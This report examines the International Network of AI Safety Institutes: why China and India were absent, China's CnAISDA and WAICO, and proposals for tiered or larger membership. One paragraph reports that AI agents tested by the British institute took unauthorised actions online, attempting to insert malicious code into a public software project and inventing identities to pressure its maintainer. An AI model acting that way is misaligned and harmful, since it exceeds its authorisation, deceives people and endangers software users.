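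CnAISDA's founders clearly had the other institutes in mind. Its website said its purpose was "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad, and the official list of side events in Paris called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The proposals it presented there would make the UN the central forum for governance, but would also give safety institutes around the world an active part in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. They call for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese word translated as "association" in its name literally means "network", and Singer and colleagues suggest that the translators may have wanted to avoid confusion with the international Network.

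Once CnAISDA was in place, China no longer lacked an institute altogether. One could still argue that CnAISDA is not the kind of body the Network admits, and its status is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who became its main public advocate, wrote that it was "established with government support". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning ministry, has publicly confirmed this. Neither statement shows that CnAISDA has the formal government mandate that the Network's mission statement calls for when an office is not an institute. In 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

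CnAISDA does little testing itself either, but this is a poor reason to treat it differently from the existing members, since Kenya, for one, is not known to have run a model in the joint tests. CnAISDA's members could do the testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published an evaluation of serious risks from Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so its methods have something in common with the Network's.

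The doubt about its mandate is the better objection, though the Chinese government could remove it with a short decree. China might still not be admitted. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid scientific discussion, but according to AI Frontiers it is likely to discourage contact on technical subjects. The American centre has also named countering authoritarian influence as one of its aims in the Network. If the Network still works by consensus, as CSIS described it in 2024, an American objection would probably keep China out.

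DSIT, Britain's science ministry, listed the same ten members in December 2025 as before, and the list was still unchanged in July 2026, when CnAISDA had existed for well over a year. But the Network had not added anyone else either, so CnAISDA's absence does not show that the members considered it and turned it down.

### Contacts since the launch

Some members have dealt with Chinese bodies outside the Network. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The British and Chinese governments hold regular talks on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported the first of these, and the two sides met again in Beijing on 20 May 2026. According to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), they agreed to deepen cooperation on the governance and development of AI. The co-chairs were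 the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry and a director from the British Foreign Office, so the talks are a diplomatic channel and not evidence of joint work between CnAISDA and the British institute.

CnAISDA has mostly worked by bringing people together. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. A year later it organised a closed-door evening at the same conference on advanced AI and critical infrastructure, which covered evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Those themes overlap with the Network's, so staff of members' institutes would have had reason to attend, but that is a guess. A joint test or a signed agreement would be firm evidence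 of a working relationship in 2026, but neither is known.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built a larger organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

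At the opening of the Shanghai conference the next day, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres telling the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This is close to the case that Li and Li made in 2024. However, WAICO cannot be the reason China was missing from the San Francisco meeting, because Li Qiang proposed it eight months later.

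One member of the Network, Kenya, appears to have signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 member states, with Kenya among the original 29. None of the other nine Network members is on the list. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement names only five of the other signatories, and Kenya is not one of them. But Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, relaying a Reuters report, counted ten African signatories, and SESEC's list has ten only if Kenya is included. This is reasonable evidence that Kenya signed, though confirmation from the Kenyan government would be better.

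Kenya's membership of both organisations is easier to understand because they do different things. WAICO is an intergovernmental body with a council and a secretariat, and is open in principle to any state. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building members' skills and access to AI, matching suppliers of the technology with those who need it, and supporting the UN. Joint testing of advanced models is not among them. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, an older forum linked to the OECD. It also notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capacity of their own, so it is unclear whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt China's.

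Few of the governments at Seoul have followed China into it. Of the 28 signatories of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which include India, only Kenya and Indonesia appear on SESEC's list.

### India

India came closer to the Network than China did in 2024. It took part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits and signed the Ministerial Statement, though not the Statement of Intent. Kenya had the same formal record, but it was on the list of members in September and India was not. The Network's founding texts don't explain India's absence or mention an invitation or a refusal.

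In September 2024, Indian experts and officials were still arguing about whether the country should have an institute. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), published on 17 September, the day before the US government released its list, described the debate. Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, had talked to people in government, industry and civil society and found two camps. Supporters thought an institute on India's own terms would help international cooperation and encourage other Global South countries to follow, so that richer countries did not write the norms alone. They also thought it could supply AI testing skills that the government lacked.

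Sceptics, including policymakers and people in industry, feared another regulatory bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already had their own views. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because "the 'West' wants it". People involved in India's earlier AI diplomacy also told Chaudhuri that access to computing power mattered at least as much as the safety risks that Britain and the United States focused on.

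Chaudhuri proposed a body that need not be called an institute. It would be based at a leading technical university or a centre for social projects, with links to groups already working on AI. Visiting technologists, from Kenya and Nauru as well as Germany and the United States, could use its laboratories for work on farming, water or health. The ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

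The Indian government announced an institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's launch. Singer and colleagues report that it divided the mandate among several existing organisations, much as Canada and France had done. This design is consistent with the caution about new bureaucracies that Chaudhuri had described, and may partly reflect it. Singer and colleagues also note that India's announcement, like France's that month, did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI might become hard to control.

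The timing may partly explain India's absence. In September 2024 the Indian government had not publicly committed to setting up an institute, and an invitation to join the network might have forced a decision it was not ready to make. But as with China, the lack of an institute cannot be the whole reason.

A preference for like-minded partners explains India's absence less well than China's. India had chaired the Global Partnership on AI. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from the New Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, describes that partnership as a framework among like-minded democracies that left China out. A group built on the same principle would have had little cause to reject India. More probably, India hesitated, or the organisers wanted a small group and did not press India to join. Both explanations are inferences, and a statement from the Indian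 government would be stronger evidence.

India has since taken a leading part in the summits. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and India hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. The Network's members were due to continue their discussions there. India had its own institute by then, but five months later it was still not listed as a member of the Network.

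## Proposals to admit more members, and what came of them

US officials called the ten founding members "initial" members, which implied that others would follow. Just before the first meeting, two research groups, CSIS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published ideas for enlargement. The IAPS paper, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), proposed several grades of membership. Both groups wanted a larger Network, with conditions on who could join. Two years later, the Network is not known to have admitted anyone.

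### Arguments for a larger Network

Both papers start from the fact that AI risks cross borders. An AI system that carries out a cyberattack by itself could harm a country with no AI industry. But this is a better argument for sharing the results of safety research widely than for giving every country a seat. The Network publishes its guidance, and the AI Security Institute presents the July 2026 document as help for outside evaluators, so a government can use the guidance without being a member. A seat adds a say in what the members test and access to discussions they don't publish.

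A second argument for enlargement is that it would make safety measures more consistent across countries. CSIS warned that if ten jurisdictions each had their own measure of safety, companies would face high costs and trade would suffer. Admitting a country improves consistency most when it has advanced AI developers, since a country without them would probably adopt other countries' methods anyway. Adan and colleagues named China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as countries near the frontier that were outside the Network.

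New members might also bring money, staff and legitimacy. The IAPS paper conceded that new members would have less expertise on average than existing ones, but expected them to notice problems that a narrower group would overlook. CSIS made the same point about developing countries, and Kenya's work on Kiswahili in the joint tests supports that point. Legitimacy is harder to measure, but ten members will struggle to speak for the world when 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's rival organisation on its first day.

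### Arguments against

CSIS feared that a larger group would lose its speed and its ability to agree. If the Network decides by consensus, each new member gives one more government the power to block a decision. Adan and colleagues worried that members with different priorities would settle for the little they could all accept, and suggested leaving most of the work to small groups of members. The joint tests already worked roughly this way, with a few institutes leading and others contributing what they could. Adding members therefore need not slow the technical work much, but it could slow decisions about the Network itself.

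Members with weak expertise create extra work for stronger members, as when Singapore ran the Kenyan team's tasks. But Kenya also contributed tasks and language skills, which suggests that the extra work can be worthwhile.

The security worry is that a member with poor cybersecurity could leak test results or methods that help someone misuse AI. However, the IAPS paper recommended keeping the most sensitive material out of the full Network in any case. It suggested that only institutes whose governments already share intelligence should exchange methods for testing national security risks, and advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. Under those rules, a new member would have little sensitive material to leak.

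Existing members have had lapses too. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents that the British institute was testing in July 2026 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them, but it found and disclosed the problem itself.

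Rivalry between governments is the most serious obstacle to admitting China, but keeping rivals out has not made the members fully trust one another. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

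### Three tiers, a capacity test and regional seats

The IAPS paper proposed three tiers and cited the World Trade Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, as bodies with similar arrangements.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Votes, leadership of working groups, access to all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the Network, for example by hosting meetings |
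| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | A place in working groups, some shared resources, a view of decisions but no vote | Contribute to working groups and share information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | A place in particular projects, selected resources | Give expert advice |

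A small secretariat would organise the work. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places in it, and one to three other core members would serve in rotation.

Core members could also offer the associate tier to a country that did substantial safety work but that they were reluctant to work with closely because of cybersecurity or geopolitical concerns. Adan and colleagues had China in mind. They compared the idea to the Bletchley Park summit, where the British government invited Chinese officials to only some meetings.

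If members would not accept even that, they could leave out the Chinese government and admit particular institutions or people as observers. The paper suggested the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built a widely used evaluation platform and a set of tests for dangerous answers; the think tank CAICT; a governance institute at Tsinghua University; and four individuals, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. A project with a fixed end date would be a low-risk trial, because any difficulties would end with the project.

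AI companies could also be observers, perhaps on condition that they kept the safety promises they made at the White House and in Seoul. The proposal would have excluded them from discussions where they might gain too much influence, such as the one on the Network's priorities.

CSIS preferred a single threshold. Before joining, a government would have to show that it could "meaningfully contribute", for instance by having a minimum level of expertise and capacity. Governments below the threshold could work with the Network through partnerships with the OECD, the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS did not say how high the threshold should be or who would judge whether a government met it. The existing members would presumably decide, so politics could influence a test that looks technical.

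Regional institutes would let many countries share one seat. Adan and colleagues mentioned the idea as a way to avoid dozens of small national institutes. In 2025 Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute, along with a yearly African Union-level forum and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. This low level of activity is a good reason to pool effort, but it also suggests few governments are ready to staff or pay for a shared institute.

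The EU's seat is the nearest precedent for a regional seat, but France also has its own seat, and Germany decided in 2026 to found its own institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) justifies a national body on the ground that national security remains the responsibility of each EU member state. African governments might reason the same way, and the Network would have to decide whether Kenya kept its seat alongside a regional one.

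### How five governments would have fared

Apart from the suggestions about China, neither paper assigned countries outside the Network to a category. The results below are therefore inferences from a strict reading of the criteria.

| Government | IAPS tier, November 2024 | IAPS tier, late 2026 | CSIS capacity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Associate | Associate, unless the "Kenya AISI" proves to be an established body | Unproven in 2024; a pass since 2025 if writing tasks and checking answers is enough |
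| Germany | Associate | Associate, moving to core as its institute takes shape | Probable pass |
| India | Associate | Core | Probable pass, with no record in the joint tests |
| China | Associate, or observer status for chosen institutions | The same | Pass on technical skill |
| UAE | Associate or observer | The same, unless it has an established safety body | Probable pass on resources; unclear on safety testing |

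Kenya joined through its technology envoy's office, which satisfied the Network's own wording. Adan and colleagues expected core members to have an "established" institute or an equivalent body, as well as ample resources and strong cybersecurity. An envoy's office is hardly the equivalent of an established institute, so Kenya would probably have been an associate, able to join the tests and contribute its Kiswahili work but not to vote. If any office with a government mandate counts as an equivalent body, Kenya would have been a core member.

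Australia would have had the same problem, since the Australian Government (2026) still described its institute as "currently being established" in May 2026. Adopting tiers would therefore have meant demoting at least two governments that had joined as equals, which may be one reason the Network did not do so.

Another weakness in the scheme is that a country could have powerful models and still not qualify for core membership, because the criteria concern a government's safety work. This matters for the UAE, which the IAPS paper proposed admitting because of its AI development. The obstacle for China is political, since its laboratories' skill is not in doubt.

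India's case for membership has strengthened the most over time, because it now has an institute. Wählisch lists it alongside the ten members as having set up a comparable body. Rivalry is also a weaker objection to admitting India and the UAE than to admitting China. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that India, the UAE and six of the Network's members signed an American-led declaration in November 2026 against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology.

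### The same ten names

The Network's membership did not change between its launch and July 2026. The mission statement of November 2024 named ten founding members. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published by the UK government on 9 December 2025, lists the same ten, as do the lists that the AI Security Institute and NIST published in February 2026 and the AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting in July. These lists contradict some secondary accounts that membership grew in 2025.

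No new members are known to have joined between July and early December 2026, and no formal applications or official statements on enlargement are known from that period. There is also no sign that the Network adopted tiers or a capacity test.

Other governments do want to work with the institutes. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said "many other countries" were extremely interested in learning from the British institute. She named France, Germany and Canada as partners. Much of this cooperation is bilateral. In May Britain signed an agreement with Australia that includes support for the Network. In October it renewed one with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the agreement covers information about the risks of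 advanced AI, possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A government that can get such an agreement has less need to join the Network.

Germany comes closest to being a candidate. Its National Security Council decided to set up an institute on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" body in Berlin that draws on staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, a regulator. Its permanent legal form is undecided. Funding proposals in Germany range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the £66 million that Pralle and colleagues report for the British institute.

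Pralle and colleagues conclude from Germany's joint statements with Britain and France that it intends its institute to join the international network of such bodies. The British statement is worded more loosely. In the passage that the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces, the two governments welcome a "growing international community of public-sector institutions" and say that their joint work should contribute to it, which shows interest but is not an application to join.

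### The new name and the focus on measurement

The members confirmed the name change at their San Diego meeting in December 2025. The new name leaves out "safety" and "institutes". The British announcement attributed the change to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, which probably influenced the decision, although the announcement does not mention this.

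Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time. According to the announcement, it will help shape the members' approach to measurement. The AI Security Institute describes the role as "in 2026" without saying whether it ends that year. In practice, Britain has led the drafting of guidance. This is some of the work the IAPS paper proposed for a secretariat, and Britain and the United States had already been doing much of it informally. Neither British text gives the coordinator any power to admit members.

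The United States describes the Network in more openly national terms. NIST said in a statement on 13 February 2026 that the American centre founded the Network and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in it. The statement's references to American values and authoritarian influence might make some governments hesitate to ask to join, though they set no conditions of membership.

In principle, the focus on measurement makes joining easier. A government without a safety institute could send a measurement laboratory or a standards agency, and would not have to take a side in disputes about how dangerous AI is. Measurement also suits Germany's institute, which will have a scientific mandate and no regulatory powers.

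In other respects the change makes enlargement less likely. Technical work on evaluation requires scarce skills, so governments with small teams have less to offer. They can still contribute knowledge of languages and cultures, which remain on the members' February list of things for evaluators to consider. Governments mainly concerned with lost jobs or access to computing power have less reason to apply. The Network's announced plans after the Seoul meeting were for more guidance, especially on AI agents, and did not include enlargement.

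The United States has meanwhile focused on recruiting members for Pax Silica, its coalition on AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security. The coalition had 24 member countries by June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026), and the American official in charge said it would continue to expand.
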